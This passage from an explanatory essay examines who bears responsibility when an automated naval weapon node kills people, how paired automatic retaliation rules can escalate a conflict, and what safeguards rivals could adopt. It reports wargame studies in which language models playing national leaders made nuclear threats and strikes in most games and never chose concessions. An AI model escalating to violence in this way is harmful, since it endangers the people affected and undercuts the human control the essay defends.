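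The US Supreme Court has since narrowed contractors' legal protection in war zones, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan killed five people with a bomb. The Army blamed the contractor's poor supervision. An injured soldier sued the contractor, and the court ruled six to three that the claim could go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. The court rejected the idea that war bars every claim against a contractor. The dissenters warned that juries in such trials would be asked to judge military decisions.

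*Hencely* does not settle what would happen to the maker of a control node. It concerned an American soldier and a service contract, and the majority did not mention *Koohi*. If the frigate were American, *Boyle* would protect the maker provided the navy had expressly approved a design that treats a missing transponder check as a missing code, and knew the danger. If the specifications did not address the point, *Boyle* would probably not apply. The maker would then rely on *Koohi*, and the families would reply that a coding error was never the military's own decision. Their argument would be better than the one the passengers' families had in 1992, but they might still lose.

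Human Rights Watch lists the immunity of military manufacturers and loopholes in product-liability law among the obstacles to holding makers accountable. Even without those obstacles, a foreign victim's family would need to show which line of code was defective, using records that the navy and the maker control.

### Should a state pay without proof of fault?

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) argues that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war caused by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual has committed a crime. A *tort* is a civil wrong, such as negligent driving, for which the injured person can claim compensation. Courts reshaped tort law in the industrial era, when machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to harm. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons call for a similar change in the law between states, because they are too useful for governments to give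 up and too unpredictable to be free of accidents. The paper proposes *strict liability*, under which the state pays however careful its forces were.

The proposal has since broadened. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, objects that nobody has to compensate civilians for lawful but unintended harm, whatever weapon caused it. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, recommends a permanent route to compensation rather than separate bodies for particular conflicts, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine.

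The broader version is fairer. If only autonomous weapons triggered payment, the families of those aboard the helicopter would receive money because a node fired, but nothing if a sailor had made the same mistake in good faith. The broader version also addresses the Ninth Circuit's concern about singling out a few victims. But it would cost states far more, and they have shown little interest in even the narrow version.

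Strict liability is also meant to make armed forces more careful, and here the size of the payments matters. A state that cares only about money will pay for a safety measure if

cost of the measure < fall in the chance of an accident × compensation owed

Suppose a full set of identification tests costs $50,000 per update and reduces the chance of shooting down a protected aircraft from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If the aircraft carries five people and compensation is set at the average rate of the 1996 settlement, the tests save an expected $11,000 in compensation, which is less than they cost. For an airliner carrying 290 people, they save about $650,000. Compensation at that rate would encourage a navy to protect airliners but not helicopters on rescue missions. Higher awards would help, and so would a duty to publish the cause of each accident, because governments also want to avoid embarrassment.

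Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it punishes nobody. That is true, but the families of the Iran Air passengers waited years for money while the two governments argued about fault and jurisdiction. A state could pay promptly and leave blame to a separate inquiry.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone would deserve that blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He considered a weapon that learns from experience and makes its own choices. Its programmers can't foresee what it will learn, and may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. Its commander can't control its choices. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such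 weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who act on their own initiative but are too young to bear full responsibility.

Unlike the machine in Sparrow's case, the frigate's node applied fixed rules, and anyone who had replayed an earlier medical flight after the update could have predicted what it would do. The difficulty is that several people each made a small mistake. A node with a learned classifier would be closer to Sparrow's case, especially if it kept learning at sea.

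The usual reply to Sparrow is that responsibility rests with the people who deploy the weapon. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology itself. Commanders who delegate the execution of an attack remain responsible for it. On this view, a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable should not give it lethal authority. Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision. The navy still relieves the captain of command, because a captain must build a crew that acts responsibly without supervision.

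This reply shows that someone can always be made to explain and someone can always be made to pay, but not that someone always deserves blame. Imagine a captain who switches on a well-tested node to protect 200 sailors, knowing there is a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong shot. If that happens, the captain should explain the decision and the state should compensate the victims, but it would be harsh to call the captain a wrongdoer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires more than explanation and compensation. Others may think these are enough when the risk was worth taking, since people accept the same from surgeons.

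Filler's standard also needs a limit. No captain can read all of a node's code, so captains have to rely on the people who certify it. Those people become responsible for hidden faults in the code, but the captain is still responsible for asking what they tested.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks the gap remains open because so much work on it focuses on legal compliance. The word "responsibility" comes from a Latin term for pledging something in return, and Schwarz uses it to describe a relationship with the people affected by the use of force. This is a useful correction to inquiries that report only to an admiral. The families of those aboard the helicopter are also owed an explanation, even if the navy decides not to dismiss anyone.

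### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such a machine to count as under human control. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under *tracing*, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for those actions.

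Neither condition requires a human veto. A node that fires in half a second can satisfy tracking if it reliably spares whatever its commander has reason to spare. Before the update, the frigate's node spared aircraft with listed codes. Afterwards it fired at them, although the commander still had the same reasons to spare them, so tracking failed. Tracing also failed, because no single person understood both what the new software did and what traffic it would meet in the strait.

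The test is more useful before an accident than after one, because it can show a navy that it has lost control of a node but not how to divide the blame. A navy might also try to satisfy the tracing condition by putting one officer's name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that officer to understand the system, so a name alone would not be enough, but it would give an inquiry someone easy to blame.

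### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people in that officer's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish observes that the nearest human operator in an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although a control room light showed only that the computer had signalled a valve to close, not that the valve had stayed open.

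The watch officer on the frigate is likely to be blamed unfairly. The officer switched on the node as ordered and could not have stopped the shot, but an inquiry looking for the last human action would still end with that officer.

Filler describes how senior leaders can claim that they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down to people with little practical power to intervene. Investigators can guard against this by asking what each person could have known and changed at the time. Holding the sleeping captain in Filler's example responsible is not scapegoating, because captains have real power over how their ships run and accept that responsibility when they take command. A watch officer lacks that power and has not accepted that responsibility.

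Elish's idea can be taken too far. Faulty equipment misled the crew of the *Gettysburg*, but that doesn't fully excuse the people who could have ordered a cease-fire and didn't.

### What a log can and can't do

Better records would make it harder to blame the wrong person. Filler distinguishes *traceability*, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from *accountability*, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. Aegis recorded the airliner's climb in 1988, and investigators could read the tapes within weeks, but no court ever used them to decide who was responsible.

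For a fast node, the log has to capture what nobody saw:

| Record | What it would show about the helicopter |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data from before and after the shot | The helicopter was sending a protected code |
| The result of every check, with "not run" separate from "nothing found" | The transponder check had not run for two days |
| Software version, with a digital fingerprint of the code | The node was running the new update |
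| Settings in force, including the rule and the protected list | The rule allowed automatic fire at slow tracks, and the code was on the list |
| Every approval, with the name, the time and what the person was shown | Who accepted tests on missiles alone, who installed the update and who approved the rule |
| Times of classification, launch and any order to stop | Half a second passed, and nobody tried to intervene |

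The raw data matter most. A log of the node's conclusions alone would have repeated its error and made the shot look correct.

Engagements that last microseconds are harder to record. An ordinary quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by a microsecond every second, so two computers without a shared clock would soon disagree about which event came first. A jammer that answers 10,000 radar pulses a second and records 32 bytes for each fills about 1.2 gigabytes an hour, but the raw signal, at a billion two-byte samples a second, fills 7.2 terabytes an hour. The node could keep the latest minute of raw signal in memory, about 120 gigabytes, and save it permanently whenever an engagement ends or something looks wrong.

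The log also has to be protected from tampering by people it might embarrass. Each entry can include a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the fingerprints that follow. Sending the newest fingerprint ashore every few minutes would stop anyone from rewriting the whole log unnoticed. These measures don't help if a sensor recorded false data or if the navy keeps the log secret from the families.

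### Dividing responsibility for the helicopter

Filler would make developers responsible for foreseeable flaws in the design, operators for judging the context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the laws and institutions around them. Applied to the original case, in which the captain had no warning of the fault, this gives a workable division:

| Who | What they should answer for | What could follow |
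|---|---|---|
| The state | The failure to take feasible precautions, and the harm itself | Compensation, an apology and removal of the faulty software from the fleet |
| The captain | Letting the node fire at slow aircraft without approval | A public explanation, and possibly loss of command |
| The watch officer | Switching on the node as ordered | Giving evidence, without blame for the shot |
| The technical officer | Installing the update without repeating the tests | Discipline, if the navy's procedures required the tests |
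| The naval test office | Certifying the update after tests on missiles alone | Discipline for whoever approved the tests, and new test rules |
| The maker | Treating a missing check as a missing code, and helping to release an update without testing that change | A claim by the navy under the contract, and perhaps a lawsuit |

The test office and the maker deserve the largest share of the blame. They had the time, the equipment and the job of finding the fault, and they were not under fire. The captain's share is smaller but real, because the decision about slow aircraft would have been poor even if the software had worked.

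The state should pay the families first, since it can do so before the parties agree on how to divide liability. It could then try to recover part of the money from the maker under their contract. That would give the maker a financial reason to test transponder checks even if no family could sue it. But if the navy had approved the flawed design, the state's claim would be weak, and taxpayers would bear the cost.

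## Can fast nodes on opposing sides escalate a conflict before people can intervene?

The frigate's node fired once and stopped because the medical helicopter couldn't shoot back. If the node had fired at a rival's warship, a second node might have returned fire within seconds. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who also worked at the Pentagon, warned that such exchanges could grow into a "flash war". The name echoes the 2010 flash crash in share prices.

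Scharre's argument starts with competition between armed forces, which automate because faster reactions give them an advantage. Each side's progress pushes the other to automate too. Both sides keep their systems secret, so nobody can test the two together. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that opposing military AI systems will meet for the first time in a real crisis. One node then fires, either by mistake or because its rules classify an action by the other side as an attack. The other node fires back as its designers intended, and the first responds. By the time a leader hears about the first shot, dozens more may have followed.

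The exchange can begin without a shot. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala imagines software that estimates a 70 percent chance of an enemy attack and orders a defensive posture. The enemy's software classifies that posture as preparation for an attack and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the original forecast.

### Two moderate rules that grow when paired

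An invented example shows how two sensible rules can combine badly. Blue and Red have missile batteries on opposite shores of a strait, with 60 missiles each. Blue's node may fire back four missiles for every five it detects. Its designers tested it against a copy of itself, and an accidental volley of ten faded (10, 8, 6, 5 and so on). Red's node fires back three for every two, because its designers expect Blue to shoot down a third of Red's missiles. Their simulated exchanges also faded, because they assumed an enemy that would fire back one missile for every two.

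One night a false track leads Blue's node to fire ten missiles. Each node needs ten seconds to detect a volley and respond.

| Seconds after the mistake | Who fires | Missiles fired | Missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | Red | 15 | 45 |
| 20 | Blue | 12 | 38 |
| 30 | Red | 18 | 27 |
| 40 | Blue | 14 | 24 |
| 50 | Red | 21 | 6 |
| 60 | Blue | 17 | 7 |
| 70 | Red | 6 | 0 |
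| 80 | Blue | 5 | 2 |

If Blue fires *a* missiles for each one it detects and Red fires *b*, every round trip multiplies the volley by *a* × *b*. The exchange fades if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Here it is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the exchange grows. Neither side's designers could calculate the product because they knew only their own side's number.

Sensor errors can have the same effect. If two nodes each fire nine missiles for every ten they detect, the product of their response ratios is 0.81, so their exchange should fade. If debris and decoys make each node count a quarter more missiles than there are, the product rises to about 1.27 and the exchange should grow.

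In the example, the exchange ends because Red runs out of missiles. Ammunition supply reliably limits how long missile batteries can fire, but a jammer or a program that sends hostile packets has no such limit.

Travel time also slows the exchange, provided the nodes respond to hits rather than launches. If the missiles took 95 seconds to cross the strait and each node waited for them to arrive, the same nine volleys would take almost 13 minutes. Somebody could probably reach a switch in that time. But a commander who waits may lose the launchers, so there is a military reason to have the nodes respond to launches instead.

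Political control limits how far the fighting spreads. A battery with authority over one strait can't bomb the other side's capital, and other forces join in only if people order them to or have already authorised their nodes to do so. The most likely result of a runaway exchange is therefore a short, bloody incident, after which two governments have to decide how to respond, and their decisions could still lead to a major war.

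### What the evidence shows

No publicly known conflict has escalated because automated systems kept responding to each other. The comparison with markets is only an analogy, and it fits computer networks better than missiles, since missiles, unlike trades and data packets, take minutes to arrive.

Conflicts have escalated even with people making the decisions. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes an example from February 2018. An armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from, and Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended only after Russia intervened. People can, however, reconsider before they act. In 2019, after Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump ordered a strike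 and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. An automated node with authority to retaliate would have struck long before he cancelled.

Both incidents began with an uncrewed aircraft. The Forge argues that drones make crises more dangerous, because leaders take bigger risks when no pilot can die. But it also cites wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Both effects may have occurred in 2019. The absence of a crew probably encouraged Iran to shoot, and Trump cancelled the strike partly because it seemed disproportionate.

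*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an early wargame in which players switched their autonomous systems to different settings to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. It called the work exploratory. A wargame's designers decide how its imaginary machines behave, so the result shows that unintended escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

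Signalling with autonomy settings has some logic. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) retells a thought experiment by Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis. If President Kennedy had programmed the American fleet to fire on any ship that ran the blockade, and had convinced Moscow of it, the threat would have been very credible but also very hard to withdraw if a Soviet captain had made a mistake.

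Keating also took part in a wargame about Taiwan at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. The players, who were congressional staff and China specialists, advised China's president on whether to turn on an AI hub that ran the air and missile defences of every ship in the region. The hub had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the hub then malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway, and American politicians called for retaliation. Because the organisers wrote the malfunction into the story, the game is no evidence of how often such systems fail. It does suggest that people are reluctant to give up human approval, at least in a wargame.

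In most of the newer experiments, a language model plays a national leader or adviser. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a move, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, in 95 percent of games, a figure commentators often misquote as the rate of nuclear use. Tactical nuclear use ranged from 64 percent of GPT-5.2's games to 86 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

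In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The simulation also occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one, without telling the opponent that it was an accident. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident of this kind had escalated a choice that was already extreme.

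League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne. Their AI players wrote their own moves and set their own aims, and two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the instruction led to nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goal or the format explains the difference. If the goal explains it, that matters for control nodes, because every node has a goal that somebody wrote.

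The largest of these studies found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 multiple-choice questions to eight models, five times each. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of those questions, which is poor consistency for an adviser. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a Taiwan game in which the human team kept escalating while the AI tried to limit the confrontation.

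So it is unclear whether language models are more warlike than people, and the answer seems to depend heavily on the set-up. None of these experiments involved two fire-control systems responding to each other within seconds. They are more relevant to the advice a leader might get in the hours after such an exchange. The product of the two retaliation rules is a better guide to the exchange itself than any of the games.

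### Does the side that keeps human approval lose?

A common reply to these concerns is that they don't matter because the slower side will be defeated. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, claims that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting is accelerating from human speed to machine speed. An article in The Cipher Brief argues more carefully that if an opponent lets its machines act without a human check, a force that keeps the check will be slower by orders of magnitude and will lose some operations because of it. The article limits this claim to particular kinds of decision and says it is easier to defend for computer networks than for lethal force.

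Whether it is true depends on how much time the task allows and who sets the pace.

| Task | Who sets the pace | What waiting for approval costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rocket fired at a tank | The attacker | Possibly the tank and its crew |
| Stopping a supersonic missile | The attacker | A second shot, and perhaps the ship |
| Blocking hostile network traffic | The attacker | Possibly the network |
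| Stopping a single slow drone | The attacker, who allows minutes | Almost nothing |
| Striking a mobile launcher | The launcher's crew, who will drive away | Some launchers escape |
| Striking a bridge or a headquarters | The side that is striking | Very little |
| Opening a new front | The side that is opening it | Very little, unless it loses surprise |

The argument is correct for the first three rows, but people are wrong to use them to justify automating the last two, where the enemy's speed doesn't force anyone to hurry.

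Mobile launchers are the hardest case. AI Frontiers describes how Iranian crews in the 2026 war brought out hidden missiles and drones while American drones circled overhead, searching for the weapons before they could be fired. One military analysis called it a "90-second war" that went on for months. An officer can approve a strike in 90 seconds if the drone crew has already checked the area for civilians, but not if the check has yet to begin. Requiring approval will let some launchers escape and perhaps fire later, but that is much less serious than losing the war.

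As with Lavender's list in Gaza, large numbers of targets don't rule out human review. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, and eight officers working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each target. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of those strikes without bringing strategic success. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that choosing targets faster decides wars, though slower strikes might have achieved even less.

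The argument also assumes that the opponent will remove people from its own decisions. China is building networks to find and attack targets quickly, but according to AI Frontiers its leaders want AI to help them steer operations from Beijing. Leaders with that aim would have little reason to let a battery commander's software start a fight. AI Frontiers also notes that before the First World War many people thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first, but these technologies turned out to favour the defence.

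Winning faster is not always safer. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if AI let the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Automatic retaliation also creates a risk. If a node always returns fire, anyone who can fake a convincing attack, including a third country, can choose when it fires and use it to start a war.

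### Nuclear decisions

Leaders usually have 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response, according to AI Frontiers. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut that to less than ten, because they can get much closer before being detected. Leaders under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. But a president gains nothing by deciding in half a second, and a country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to find out whether the warning was real.

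Nodes that control conventional weapons can make it harder for an opponent to wait before responding. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, described to Keating a scenario in which a conventionally armed long-range American missile fails at launch. Battle-management software then picks the next-best weapon, which is on a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice makes sense for hitting the target, but it leaves China far less time to work out whether it is under nuclear attack.

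According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle together in November 2024, and a US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. These are statements and national rules, not a treaty. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and that these states objected to its vague wording.

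The same Russian outlet, citing the South China Morning Post, reported talks on a three-way agreement about human control during the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen. The leaders announced no arms-control commitments. Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired that February. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements about AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than traditional arms-control agreements.

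Few leaders want to hand over the most important decision they could ever make, so the pledges are probably sincere, but they also require little sacrifice. They cover neither the software that sorts warnings for a president nor a conventional battery like Blue's, whose mistake could start the crisis.

### What rivals could do together, or alone

One way to limit escalation could be to let nodes intercept incoming weapons automatically but require a person's approval to fire at the launchers. If Red adopts that rule in the strait, *b* is zero, so the product is zero whatever Blue's rule is. Red shoots down as many of the ten missiles as it can, and the exchange stops there unless an officer decides otherwise.

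Either side can therefore break the loop alone. Experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused or cheated (Breaking Defense, 2024). But if the attack is real, Red may lose launchers while the officer decides. Hiding the launchers or spreading them out would reduce that risk.

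A fixed delay is a milder limit. If both nodes had to wait five minutes before firing at launchers, the 80-second exchange would take more than 40 minutes. Marwala similarly argues for governing how fast such systems respond as well as what they do.

Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping such a promise. Satellites can count launchers but can't inspect software, and an operator can switch a node from approval to automatic in seconds. Inspectors could look for a physical lock between the node and its offensive launchers, but they could confirm the lock's position only on the day of their visit. After an incident, a government could release its node's records. Its rival would have more reason to trust them if a neutral country already held digital fingerprints of the files. These fingerprints would not reveal the files' contents.

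Separation zones are much easier to verify, because radar and satellites show where ships are. Two fleets that stay 100 kilometres apart have almost six minutes' warning of a subsonic missile and 100 seconds' warning of a supersonic one, if aircraft or other sensors can detect missiles beyond the horizon. Distance doesn't help in computer networks, and many straits are too narrow for separation zones.

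Hotlines address what happens after the exchange. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals two scholars published in September 2026. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated US–China military line for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the term for different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Neither government has adopted the proposals, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, which adds that experts question how well the existing military channel would work in a fast crisis.

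The exchange across the strait lasted 80 seconds, too short for a phone call to stop it. A call could still keep Red from bombing Blue's airfields an hour later, if Red believes the first volley was a mistake. The Forge suggests extending hotlines to operational commanders, who could explain an incident sooner than their presidents could. Blue's commander would be more convincing after switching every nearby battery to human approval, and could offer to let Red's officers inspect the locks.
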